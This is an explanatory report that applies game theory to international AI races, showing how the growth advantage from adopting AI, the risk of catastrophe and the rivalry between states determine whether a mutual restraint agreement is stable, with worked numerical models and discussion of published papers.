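# How the growth advantage from adopting AI decides whether mutual restraint is stable

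## Restraint as a game between two rivals

Mutual restraint is an arrangement in which rival states each hold back a technology they could develop or use. Arms control is a familiar example. Restraint is harder with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the systems that might cause a catastrophe might also make their owner much richer. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to assess whether such an arrangement can last. An analyst lists what each state gets from every combination of choices, then looks for combinations in which neither state would gain by changing only its own choice.

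In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports the usual objection that even if every state would be better off under a moratorium, each would have a reason to break it. Whether the objection holds depends on the payoffs, meaning how much each state values each outcome.

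### Two states, four outcomes

Two states in identical positions each decide once whether to restrain or adopt AI, without knowing the other's decision. The outcome is *mutual restraint* if neither adopts and *mutual adoption* if both do. If only one adopts, that state is *adopting alone* and its rival is *left behind*. The table gives one state's payoffs in made-up units, with higher numbers being better, after subtracting the expected loss from any catastrophe. The rival faces the same payoffs.

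| | Rival restrains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 10 (mutual restraint) | 4 (left behind) |
| **State adopts** | 12 (adopting alone) | 6 (mutual adoption) |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a state the best outcome, given what its rival does. Adopting gives the state 12 rather than 10 if the rival restrains, and 6 rather than 4 if the rival adopts. Adopting is the best response in both cases, which makes it a *dominant strategy*. The same is true for the rival, so both adopt and each gets 6, although each would have got 10 if both had restrained.

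A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which neither side could gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual adoption is an equilibrium here because a state that switched to restraint would drop from 6 to 4. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either state could move from 10 to 12 by *defecting*, which means adopting while an understanding of mutual restraint is in place.

If the payoff for adopting alone falls from 12 to 9 and the other payoffs stay the same, a state that trusts its rival to show restraint will do so too, because it prefers 10 to 9. A state that expects its rival to adopt will still adopt, because it prefers 6 to 4. Mutual restraint and mutual adoption are now both equilibria, even though relations between the two states have not improved.

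### Five games

Keep mutual restraint at 10 and being left behind at 4, vary the other two payoffs, and five different games appear.

| Game | Adopting alone | Mutual adoption | Ranking, best to worst | Equilibrium | What an agreement must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 6 | adopting alone, mutual restraint, mutual adoption, left behind | both adopt | enforcement |
| Assurance game | 9 | 6 | mutual restraint, adopting alone, mutual adoption, left behind | both restrain, or both adopt | reassurance |
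| Deadlock | 12 | 11 | adopting alone, mutual adoption, mutual restraint, left behind | both adopt | nothing: there is no common interest in restraint |
| Harmony | 3 | 1 | mutual restraint, left behind, adopting alone, mutual adoption | both restrain | nothing: restraint needs no agreement |
| Chicken | 12 | 1 | adopting alone, mutual restraint, left behind, mutual adoption | one adopts, the other restrains | enforcement |

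The first table shows a *prisoner's dilemma*. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The dilemma arises even if each player knows only its own payoffs, so reassurance about the rival's intentions doesn't help. An agreement has to lower the payoff from defecting. For example, a sanction that took 3 units from a lone adopter would reduce its payoff from 12 to 9.

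That sanction would turn the game into an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, traces the name to the economist Amartya Sen's 1967 work on how much a society should save. Sen's isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the rest do. In the assurance problem, each would cooperate if sure that everyone else would. The only obstacle is then doubt about what others will do, which inspection can remove. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that verification does not change the payoffs. It works because a state that cheats can expect its rival to notice and adopt AI too, so cheating leads to mutual adoption.

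Diplomacy has no role in two of the games. In *deadlock*, both states would rather adopt together than restrain together. In *harmony*, each restrains whatever the other does, here because a second adopter would add so much danger that each would rather be left behind than adopt too. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, relays the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to suspect deadlock before asking why the parties to a conflict failed to act on a common interest. Two states racing to build the same technology may be in a prisoner's dilemma, may have failed to trust each other in an assurance game, or may be in deadlock because both prefer having the technology to restraining together.

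*Chicken* takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Its ranking of outcomes differs from that of the prisoner's dilemma only in the last two places, as W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* sets out, but this means neither side has a dominant strategy. Each state wants to adopt AI while its rival holds back, and will hold back itself only if it believes that the rival will not. A pact of mutual restraint still needs enforcement, though the fear that both will adopt gives each state some reason to comply.

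Writers on AI disagree about which of these games the great powers are in. Katzke and Futerman argue that they are in a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it also risks war, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. They conclude that a state confident that its rival was holding back would hold back too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, each state's score is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. A state that slows down alone always lowers its score.

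Much of this disagreement is over what the payoffs should count. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so a state never gains by slowing down alone. Two equal rivals gain by slowing down together if ψ is above 1, meaning that each minds its rival's capability more than it values its own, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is below 1, both score higher when both are fast, and the game is a deadlock. The deadlock becomes a dilemma only if the payoffs include the danger of AI that people cannot control, which the competing states in that model set aside. Katzke and Futerman include this danger, but they assume that states are rational and well informed about it. A government that did not see the danger would have different payoffs.

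Adding risk can change the game, just as adding reward can. The single-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) form a deadlock: 2.4 for being the only unsafe player, 2 each if both are unsafe, 1 each if both are safe, and 0.6 for being the only safe one. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each if nothing goes wrong. If the unsafe pair face more than about a 13% chance of losing everything at the end, mutual safety has the higher expected payoff, although each player still earns more in any single round by being unsafe.

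Rivals are seldom in identical positions, and they may rank the outcomes differently. Roussel and colleagues give one state a lead in their model and find that, under some conditions, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is confident of winning anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

### Jervis and the size of the stakes

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why some states cooperate and others do not, and explained the difference partly by the size of the payoffs, not by hostility alone. In a security dilemma, much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. A British navy strong enough to protect the shipping lanes, for example, could also threaten any country with a coast. Two states that are content with the world as it is may therefore arm against each other,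 and no higher authority can hold them to a promise not to.

Jervis argued that two rivals are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less from being exploited, gain less from exploiting the other, or lose more if both defect. Expectations also matter, because a state that expects its rival to cooperate has less to fear from cooperating.

Jervis gave most weight to how badly a state would be hurt if its rival exploited it. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. For example, opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain.

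The analysis can easily go wrong if it leaves out an outcome, as in a British army memorandum of 1903 that Jervis reproduces in a footnote. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain. Nicholson favoured building. He left out the fourth outcome, in which neither side builds, and Jervis remarks that this strongly biased the analysis. The omission also makes it impossible to tell whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, since that depends on whether building alone was worth more to Britain than neither side building.

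Most of Jervis's evidence is historical examples like this one, with some support from laboratory games, and the payoffs are mainly security and territory. Jervis argued that for states with large and diverse economies, the gains from trade had rarely if ever been enough to prevent war. Before the Second World War, for example, the United States was Japan's most important trading partner. Governments may care more about safety or rank than about income, so a forecast of economic growth is not enough to determine their payoffs.

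Oye, building on Jervis, described how a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt if the gains from mutual cooperation rise relative to the gains from exploitation. Bruns (2018) extends this sequence to a game with no conflict. Oye added that in a game states play only once, only the ranking of the payoffs matters. This is important for growth because a payoff can rise a long way without changing what a rational state does, until it overtakes another payoff and the game changes.

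### What growth does to the payoffs

The *growth premium* is the extra output a state gains by adopting while its rival restrains, compared with both restraining. It is written *g* when measured in percentage points a year and *G* when measured in payoff units. The *shared risk cost* is the expected loss from catastrophe that both states bear when one adopts. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 and the shared risk cost is 3. With a premium of 5, adopting alone is worth 10 + 5 − 3 = 12, and the game is the prisoner's dilemma in the first table. With a premium of 2, adopting alone is worth 9, and the game is an assurance game.

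Besides raising this payoff, a technology that speeds up growth also offers a *prize for adopting alone*. This prize is the premium itself, and it tempts even a state that fully trusts its rival. Jervis would have called it an offensive incentive to defect. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that, when the prize is geopolitical supremacy, shrinking the winner's advantage makes a mutual pause stable at a lower perceived cost of catastrophe.

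The *loss from being left behind* falls on a state that keeps its word while its rival pulls ahead. Fear of this loss can lead a state to abandon restraint. In the assurance game above, a state does best to restrain only if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will restrain too. If the payoff from being left behind is 0 instead of 4, the figure rises to about 86%. The ranking of outcomes is unchanged, so the game is the same, but restraint is much harder to sustain. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States dreads a Chinese superintelligence as much as a loss of control, it builds one, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

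The *forgone dividend* is the extra output both states would have gained by adopting together. If it is worth 4 to each state and the shared risk when both adopt reduces each state's payoff by 8, mutual adoption is worth 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 to each. Trust does not preserve restraint when the dividend is large, because two states that adopt together are not cheating each other.

How much growth the states give up depends on what the restraint covers. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable, and they would restrict only projects to build superintelligence. The states would give up less growth under this narrower restraint, provided that ordinary AI can deliver most of the growth.

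### Delay and lasting abstention

Restraint may mean *delay*, where the states adopt AI later and still receive the dividend, or *lasting abstention*, where they never receive it. The Future of Life Institute's statement describes a delay of unknown length that ends when its conditions for safety and public support are met. Roussel and colleagues likewise use "pause" for a temporary halt to maximise safety. In their model, a pause is fully safe and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

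The choice between delay and abstention can change the game even if the technology stays the same. Suppose that the assurance game's premium of 2 and dividend of 4 describe a delay, so they count only the output that the states lose while they wait. Under abstention, the states also lose all the output that would have come afterwards, say another 5 units. With mutual restraint kept at 10 as the baseline, the premium rises to 7 and the dividend to 9. Adopting alone is then worth 10 + 7 − 3 = 14, and mutual adoption 10 + 9 − 8 = 11. Both are better than mutual restraint, so the game becomes a deadlock. Two states that could have kept to a pause if they trusted each other would both want to abandon a permanent ban.

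This arithmetic holds the risk constant, which makes delay look better than it is. If the technology is as dangerous after the pause as before it, waiting only postpones the catastrophe, whereas abstention avoids it. The advantage of delay is real only if the states use the time to make adoption safer. If they keep renewing the pause because the safety work has not succeeded, it becomes more like abstention, and the forgone dividend grows with each renewal.

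## How large the advantage must be before defection dominates

A state that is certain its rival will restrain defects if the growth premium is larger than the danger it would create by adopting alone. A state that is unsure about its rival must weigh more than these two factors, and may defect at a much smaller premium.

### A model with a variable premium

The following model is this report's own illustration and uses made-up numbers. Two identical states each choose once between restraint and adoption. An adopter gains extra output worth *G*, whatever its rival does. Adoption also endangers both states, with a shared expected loss of *k1* if one adopts and *k2* if both do. Each state counts a fraction *w* of its rival's gain as its own loss, where *w*, the rivalry weight, ranges from 0 to 1. All payoffs are relative to mutual restraint, which scores 0.

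| Outcome for one state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | 0 |
| Adopting alone | G − k1 |
| Left behind | −wG − k1 |
| Mutual adoption | (1 − w)G − k2 |

Suppose that k1 is 3, k2 is 4 and w is 0.5. As the premium rises, the two states pass through four games.

| Premium G | Adopting alone | Mutual adoption | Left behind | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −3.75 | −3.25 | harmony |
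| 2 | −1 | −3 | −4 | assurance game |
| 5 | 2 | −1.5 | −5.5 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | −8 | deadlock |

The states' incentives change at premiums of 1, 3 and 8. Below 1, a state loses by adopting even if its rival has already adopted, because adopting would add one unit of danger and less than one unit of output. Between 1 and 3, a state gains by adopting alongside its rival but loses by adopting alone. Above 3, the premium exceeds the danger of adopting alone, so each state adopts whatever it expects the other to do. Both would still be better off restraining together until the premium reaches 8. Above 8, the half of the gain that each state keeps despite the rivalry exceeds the danger of both adopting, so neither wants an agreement to restrain.

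The same comparisons give the boundaries for any values of k1, k2 and w, as long as a second adopter adds less danger than the first.

| Game | General range of G | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | below k2 − k1 | below 1 |
| Assurance game | k2 − k1 to k1 | 1 to 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | k1 to k2/(1 − w) | 3 to 8 |
| Deadlock | above k2/(1 − w) | above 8 |

Defection becomes dominant when the growth advantage reaches k1. Neither the rivalry weight nor the danger of both states adopting affects this threshold, because a state that trusts its rival completely expects to be the only adopter if it defects.

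### How much trust restraint requires

In the assurance range a state's choice depends on *q*, the probability it gives to its rival's restraint. If the rival does restrain, the state is better off by k1 − G for having restrained too. If the rival adopts, the state is worse off by G − (k2 − k1) for having held back. Restraint is the better bet as long as

q(k1 − G) ≥ (1 − q)(G − (k2 − k1)).

The lowest q that satisfies this condition is the required trust:

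q* = (G − (k2 − k1)) / (2k1 − k2).

With the numbers above, q* is (G − 1)/2. A state must be at least 25% confident that its rival will show restraint if the premium is 1.5, 50% if it is 2, and 75% if it is 2.5. As the premium approaches 3, the state must be almost certain of its rival's restraint. If inspections could make each state 70% confident in the other, restraint would be stable at a premium of 2 but not at 2.5.

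Oye points out that only the ranking of payoffs matters in a game played once, but this holds only for a state that is sure what its rival will do. For a state in doubt, every increase in the premium matters, and here each extra tenth of a unit raises the required trust by five percentage points. The growth advantage can therefore undermine an agreement long before it makes defection dominant.

The rivalry weight doesn't appear in the formula for required trust either. When a rival adopts, a state suffers from the rival's gain whether or not it adopts too, so this loss doesn't affect its choice. A loss that adoption would have prevented, such as military defeat, raises the required trust because it makes holding back more dangerous. But a state certain that its rival will hold back would still switch to adopting at k1.

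### The danger of a second adopter

The assurance range runs from k2 − k1 to k1, so it shrinks as the second adopter adds more risk. If the second adds as much risk as the first, k2 is twice k1 and the range vanishes. With k1 at 3 and k2 at 6, the game changes from harmony to a prisoner's dilemma at a premium of 3. Reassurance alone would not change the outcome at any premium, because both sides hold back even without trust below 3 and restraint requires enforcement above it.

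Whether this is realistic depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose each state's AI project has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each state loses 100 units. One project then creates an expected loss of 10 for each state. Two create an expected loss of 19, because there is a 1% chance that both fail, and the second failure would add no further loss. The assurance range is only 9 to 10. If the danger comes instead from anyone crossing a technical threshold, after which a second system adds little danger, k2 is close to k1 and the range is as wide as it can be.

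A second adopter might also be more dangerous than the first, for example if two racing states both neglect safety. If k1 is 3 and k2 is 8, the game is chicken at premiums between 3 and 5. Each state adopts if it expects the other to hold back, and holds back if it expects the other to adopt.

### Rivalry and relative gains

The rivalry weight represents the realist side of an old dispute in international relations. Liberal scholars tended to assume that states want more for themselves. Realists replied that a state must also consider who gains more, since a rival can turn extra income into military power. Two 1991 articles examined when this concern matters. Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that it hinders cooperation most when there are only two states, and much less as the number grows. Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains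 in International Relations Theory*, traced it to the possibility of war. A state has reason to worry about a rival's gain if the rival could use it in an attack, and less reason if war would do the attacker too much harm.

Snidal's argument implies that w should be high if the United States and China are the only serious contenders. Powell's implies that w depends on what AI can do, because a country with a secure nuclear deterrent is less threatened by a rival's extra national income than by a system that could disable the deterrent.

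In the example, deadlock starts at a premium of 4 when w is 0, 8 when w is 0.5, and 40 when w is 0.9. When w is 1 it never starts, because each state's gain from mutual adoption cancels out and only the danger is left. Greater rivalry therefore gives the two states more reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't help them keep one. If there were no rivalry and a second adopter added no danger, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear, because any premium large enough to tempt a trusting state would also make both states prefer mutual adoption to mutual restraint.

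All this assumes that states mind each other's gains in output but don't benefit from each other's catastrophe losses. If a state also counted a fraction w of its rival's catastrophe losses as its own gain, defection would become dominant at (1 − w)k1 instead of k1. A state that cared only about relative position (w = 1) would then defect for any positive advantage, which seems implausible for a government facing the loss of its own population. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, any positive advantage also makes defection dominant, but for a different reason. The paper's rivalry coefficient ψ corresponds to w, but its formula includes no cost of catastrophe, so k1 is zero.

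### The gap between first and second place

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first, whatever they choose. Restraint in this model means developing AGI more slowly rather than forgoing it.

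Their model has four quantities:

- *A* is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology afterwards.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5.
- *c* is the expected cost of catastrophe, which both countries bear if either accelerates.

Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50% chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the assurance game.

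Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and a country at the baseline pace has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of first place from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the shared risk cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is 15, they can restrain together, but each must be at least 80% sure that the other will restrain.

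This is a special case of the illustrative model. Measured from the payoff of mutual restraint, the premium G is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and both k1 and k2 equal c. The rivalry weight is 1, even if neither country wishes the other harm, because they are competing for one place and any improvement in one country's chances is an equal loss to the other. Competing for one place also rules out deadlock, because if both accelerate, their chances return to 50% and they face more danger with no gain.

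The condition depends only on the gap between first and second place. If AGI became worth 1,000 units more to both countries, A − B would stay the same and so would the game. Abraham and colleagues begin by citing a McKinsey estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but a government can't decide whether to accelerate from a global total like this. The government would need to know how much of that value the leader could keep from the runner-up, and for how long. If the technology spreads quickly, B is close to A and the temptation to accelerate is small even when the total is enormous. The total matters more under lasting abstention, because two countries that never build AGI give up the second-place payoff as well as the first.

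Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. In the illustrative model, this extra danger makes a state less willing to accelerate if its rival does, which lowers the required trust. It does not affect the temptation to accelerate alone, so their dividing line between the two games would stay at c.

### The probability of catastrophe

A 2026 forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses the point at which defection starts to dominate in terms of P(doom), the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. The essay responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes no strategic sense unless P(doom) is well above 50%.

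In the essay's model, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, and this is worth 0. Winning the race with a system under control is worth W, and losing to such a system costs the same amount. If the winner loses control, both sides suffer a catastrophe worth D, a negative number whose size is |D|. With p standing for P(doom), building alone is worth (1 − p)W − p|D|. This is positive, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, as long as

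p < W / (W + |D|).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a 10% probability of catastrophe. If it is 99 times as bad, the switch comes at 1%. Ash's 50% is right only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. The essay notes that Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both put the probability at 10% or more.

Passing the threshold makes restraint possible, but each side must still trust the other to hold back. When catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side must be about 90% sure that the other will hold back if P(doom) is 11%, 63% sure if it is 15%, and 44% sure if it is 20%. Two governments that both accepted the essay's argument and a risk slightly above 10% would therefore still race unless they trusted each other almost completely.

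Ash also stressed how terrible it would be to lose to a rival that had secretly built superintelligence. The author replies in a footnote that this can't turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, since a side that is sure its rival isn't building has no such loss to fear. That is correct, but the fear still raises the level of trust that restraint requires. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the required trust in the last example would rise from 44% to about 62%.

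How heavily to weigh catastrophe against victory is a matter of judgement. The author considers a ratio of nine to one conservative, because catastrophe would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. A reader commented that victory might be at least as good as catastrophe is bad for someone who expects victory to shape the long-run future. The reader added that leaders might see superintelligence as a chance to escape ageing and death. If they valued that chance as highly as they feared catastrophe, the threshold would return to 50%.

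### Does the trust dilemma assume a very high risk?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma without estimating P(doom). Their argument requires only that the dangers of building superintelligence are not negligible. They add that verification need not be close to perfect, because a state needs less trust to hold back when a race is more dangerous compared with mutual restraint.

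The paper's numerical example gives each state 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it puts the chance that its rival will cooperate above about 11%. This reading takes the second number in each cell of the printed table as the row player's payoff. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the table would describe a harmony game, in which cooperating is better whatever the rival does.

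An obvious objection is that these payoffs assume a very high risk. The premium has to be smaller than k1, and a small chance of disaster can ensure that only if the disaster is very bad compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman's example, in which the United States fears a Chinese superintelligence as much as a loss of control, supports the objection. If the chance of losing control is 10%, the United States should restrain itself only if it puts the chance of China building a superintelligence below 10%, so the required trust is 90%. A lower risk makes restraint harder, because at a 1% chance of losing control the required trust rises to 99%. It falls to 11% only if the United States believes that its own project has an 89% chance of ending in the worst outcome.

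Katzke and Futerman could reply that the states they describe want to survive and have no wish to dominate. Such a state gains little from adopting AI alone except protection from a rival, and it doesn't need that protection if it trusts the rival. The premium for adopting alone is therefore small by assumption. That assumption suits a debate about military security better than one about growth, because a government that also wants income has a reason to adopt even when nobody threatens it.

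They also argue that the danger grows with the advantage. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest and when a frightened rival might attack first. In the illustrative model, if k1 is always 20% larger than the premium G, no premium is large enough to make defection dominant. If k1 is instead 2 plus half of G, defection becomes dominant once G passes 4. The danger need not rise so closely with ordinary economic gains, because a state can earn a good deal from AI that falls far short of superintelligence.

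### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

In the models so far, the rivals are equals. Roussel and colleagues give one rival a lead and express the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence as a multiple of the value of a safe win. They sort the results into four "worlds".

| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | both pause |
| Trust | both pause, or both race |
| Preemption | both race |
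| Subversion | the leader pauses and the laggard races |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is broader, since it covers every case in which a race is the only stable outcome.

Their formulas give numerical boundaries. In the case they call "informed enemies", the winner takes everything and the states know fairly well what superintelligence requires. If two states are level, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Both race if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the world of Trust, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. If losing still brought 30% of the value of winning, mutual restraint would become stable once the harm reached about 0.8 times the value of a safe win, instead of 1.6.

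Suppose that one state has a lead that gives it an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. If catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard accepts the danger because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. Trust doesn't help, since the laggard already knows that the leader is pausing and races for that reason. An agreement would have to change the laggard's payoffs, perhaps by promising it a share of the benefits.

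The figure of 1.6 looks much lower than the forum essay's threshold. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for racing, the essay's formula gives a threshold of 5.7, meaning that catastrophe is 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Much of the difference comes from which outcome is scored as zero. On the essay's scale, where winning counts as 1, a mutual pause as 0 and losing as −1, the threshold of Roussel and colleagues becomes about 4.2. The rest arises because a lone racer in their model might still lose, whereas a lone builder in the essay is sure to finish first.

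Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. A lower risk would raise the threshold less than one might expect. For two evenly matched rivals, cutting the risk from 15% to 5% raises the threshold from 1.6 to about 2.9 times the value of a safe win. In their model, a state gains speed by giving up safety, so a less dangerous race also offers less of an advantage.

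*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, takes current investment and competitive rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing, and so have not passed the threshold. But two states in an assurance game also race if they distrust each other, so heavy investment could reflect either a lack of trust or a prisoner's dilemma.

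### The case that acceleration always dominates

Many writers believe that no realistic level of danger would make restraint rational. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable, because being a few months behind could mean being behind forever. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that an actor gains a decisive lead by accelerating if its competitors hold back, and must accelerate to avoid being eliminated if they don't.

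When a rival accelerates, fear of elimination is a reason to accelerate too, and the premium need only exceed k2 − k1, which may be close to zero. For acceleration to dominate, it must also be the better choice when the rival restrains, so the premium must exceed k1 as well. Arguments about falling behind apply only when the rival accelerates.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a stronger mathematical version of this idea. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and a failure would ruin both. Each player compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first. The expected loss from ruin is the same either way, so it cancels out and can't deter either player from deploying first, however large it is.

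Suppose that deployment costs 10, that AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, that the winner takes the whole prize and that each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Leading beats following if the prize is worth more than 20. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 120, because the expected loss from catastrophe is 50 on top of the deployment cost of 10. Between 20 and 120, both players rush to deploy AGI even though each expects to end up worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from catastrophe doubles to 200, the region extends from 20 to 220.

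The mathematics is sound, but it compares leading only with following. A player that expected its rival not to deploy would compare leading with the status quo, and the cost of catastrophe would no longer cancel out. In the suicide region, that player would always prefer to wait. The region therefore corresponds to the assurance range of the illustrative model, and greater danger widens both for the same reason. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate, arguing that the race has already begun. If that is right, the result is a strong argument for reaching an agreement early, since the same players could have kept one if they had trusted each other from the start.

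Tan also considers players who each believe they are more careful than their rival. In the same example, suppose a player gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. Deploying first then seems to prevent an expected loss of 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player will go first however small the prize. This motive grows stronger as the potential catastrophe gets worse, but it disappears if the rival isn't going to deploy.

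Competition can also make the danger worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. So a danger that grows with the prize, as Katzke and Futerman describe, will not stop competitors that expect each other to continue.

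Dasdan argues that everyone would gain from restraint because the winner of a race would probably deploy an unsafe system, so even winning has a negative expected value. But then an actor whose competitors restrained would do better to restrain as well, which contradicts Dasdan's claim that acceleration is dominant. Dasdan could avoid the contradiction by claiming only that racing is worth the risk when one actor races alone, but not when all of them race. Dasdan also allows that actors may underestimate the danger. They would then act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma when their true interests formed an assurance game, and better information could change their choice.

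*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each side's dominant policy is to sabotage the other. Repeated play, destabilising new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes the accumulating risk of misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

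Acceleration therefore always dominates only if the danger is very small or the prize for going alone is very large. Aschenbrenner relies on a large prize, which depends on a short lead becoming permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it would, and argue that the winner might gain no decisive advantage over the losers. If they are right, the prize is mainly the extra output a state can produce before its rival catches up.

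## Turning growth rates into payoffs: how much risk is extra income worth?

The threshold at which defection becomes dominant, k1, is in payoff units, but forecasters give growth in percentage points a year and catastrophe as a probability. Comparing these forecasts with k1 requires an estimate of how much people value extra income and how much they value staying alive.

### The value of income and of a year of life

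An extra $1,000 a year matters more to someone living on $2,000 than to someone living on $200,000. Economists express this with a *utility function*, which converts a person's yearly consumption into a number for how good their life is. Under *log utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. Log utility belongs to a family called CRRA (constant relative risk aversion), in which a parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Log utility has a γ of 1. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility stays below a fixed ceiling however much a person consumes.

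Economists infer the value of survival from the risks people accept for money, for example when they take a dangerous job because it pays more. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) uses a typical American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

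If c is consumption relative to today's level and death has a utility of 0, log utility is 6 + ln c, and utility with a γ of 2 is 7 − 1/c. Both equal 6 at today's consumption, but they assign very different values to large gains.

| Consumption relative to today | Log utility | Utility with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 7 |

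### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) models how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. The model includes no rival, so the society's choice is much the same as that of a state certain its rival will show restraint.

In the simpler of Jones's two versions, each year of AI use raises consumption by a proportion g and brings a probability δ of extinction. Another year of use is worth the risk as long as a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is worth less than g/δ. That value rises as people get richer, so at some point they should stop using AI.

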